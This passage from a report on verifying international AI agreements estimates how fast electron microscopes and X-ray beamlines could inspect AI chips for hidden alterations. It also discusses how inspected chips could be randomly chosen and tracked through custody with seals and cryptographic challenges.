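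For the large die, the estimate depends heavily on the microscope's speed. At the speed Puschner's group achieved on the 28 nanometre chip, one layer would take 156 days and 30 layers almost 13 years, so twenty microscopes could image only one or two large dies a year. However, the group was not aiming for speed. One square centimetre contains 4 trillion pixels 5 nanometres wide, and a microscope that records 10 million pixels per second would finish a layer in less than five days and all 30 in about 140 days. Twenty of these faster microscopes could image 48 large dies a year, compared with 20 at a beamline that scans each in ten days.

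Baker and colleagues describe three ways to save time: imaging many chips at once, using many electron beams on each layer, and grinding each of several copies down to a different layer. The last works only for finding a change to the masks. If inspectors image a different layer on each of ten chips, and only one chip has an extra wire, they will probably image one of that chip's other layers and miss the wire. To find a change in a single chip, they have to image every layer of that chip.

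X-rays leave the chip in one piece, even if the radiation ruins the circuit, and this matters if a state disputes the result. If inspectors have ground the chip to dust, the accused state can say that the inspectors damaged the layer or mixed up the pictures. Inspectors could sensibly combine the two methods, using X-rays to find suspicious spots and an electron microscope to examine them.

Laboratory X-ray instruments are too slow to be practical, even in large numbers. The one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would take almost four years to image the small die, so matching one beamline at 39 hours a die would take nearly 500 such instruments. For now, electron microscopes are the better choice for a laboratory that can destroy its samples.

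### Choosing the chips and keeping track of them

A sample is useful only if nobody can predict which chips will be in it. The two sides could each write down a secret random number, exchange sealed copies, then open them and add the numbers to choose the serial numbers for inspection, so that neither side could control the result alone. They should do this after production, and at least part of the sample should come from chips already installed in data centres. Otherwise a state could present unaltered chips at the factory and swap them later.

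The inspectors then have to know that the chip in the microscope is the one they selected. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) names the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on containers of nuclear material as the most significant precedent. Harack and colleagues mention a simpler method, in which inspectors glue glitter to a device and photograph the pattern, which is very hard to copy. They also suggest sending each device, every few seconds, a coded question that can be answered only with that device's secret key. A device would stop answering if someone removed it to alter it, but also if it broke down.

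Custody matters even more for a full check than for a sample, because every chip travels from the factory to the beamline and on to a data centre. One swapped chip would undo the benefit of scanning all the others. The X-ray images might help detect a swap. Manufactured wiring always has small irregularities, so inspectors could in principle rescan a tiny patch of an installed chip and check whether its irregularities match the original image. Nobody has shown that this works, and the chip would have to come out of its enclosure for the test.

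Each side would also have to decide whose scans to trust. A state that has altered its own chips will not report them, so only scans by the other side or a trusted third party would help catch it. China and the United States could each use their own rings to scan chips drawn from the other's data centres. If both sides insist on scanning every chip, the beam time and radiation dose double. They could avoid the second scan by running the beamline together and each keeping a full copy of the raw data, but then each would have to trust the detector and the computers that recorded it.
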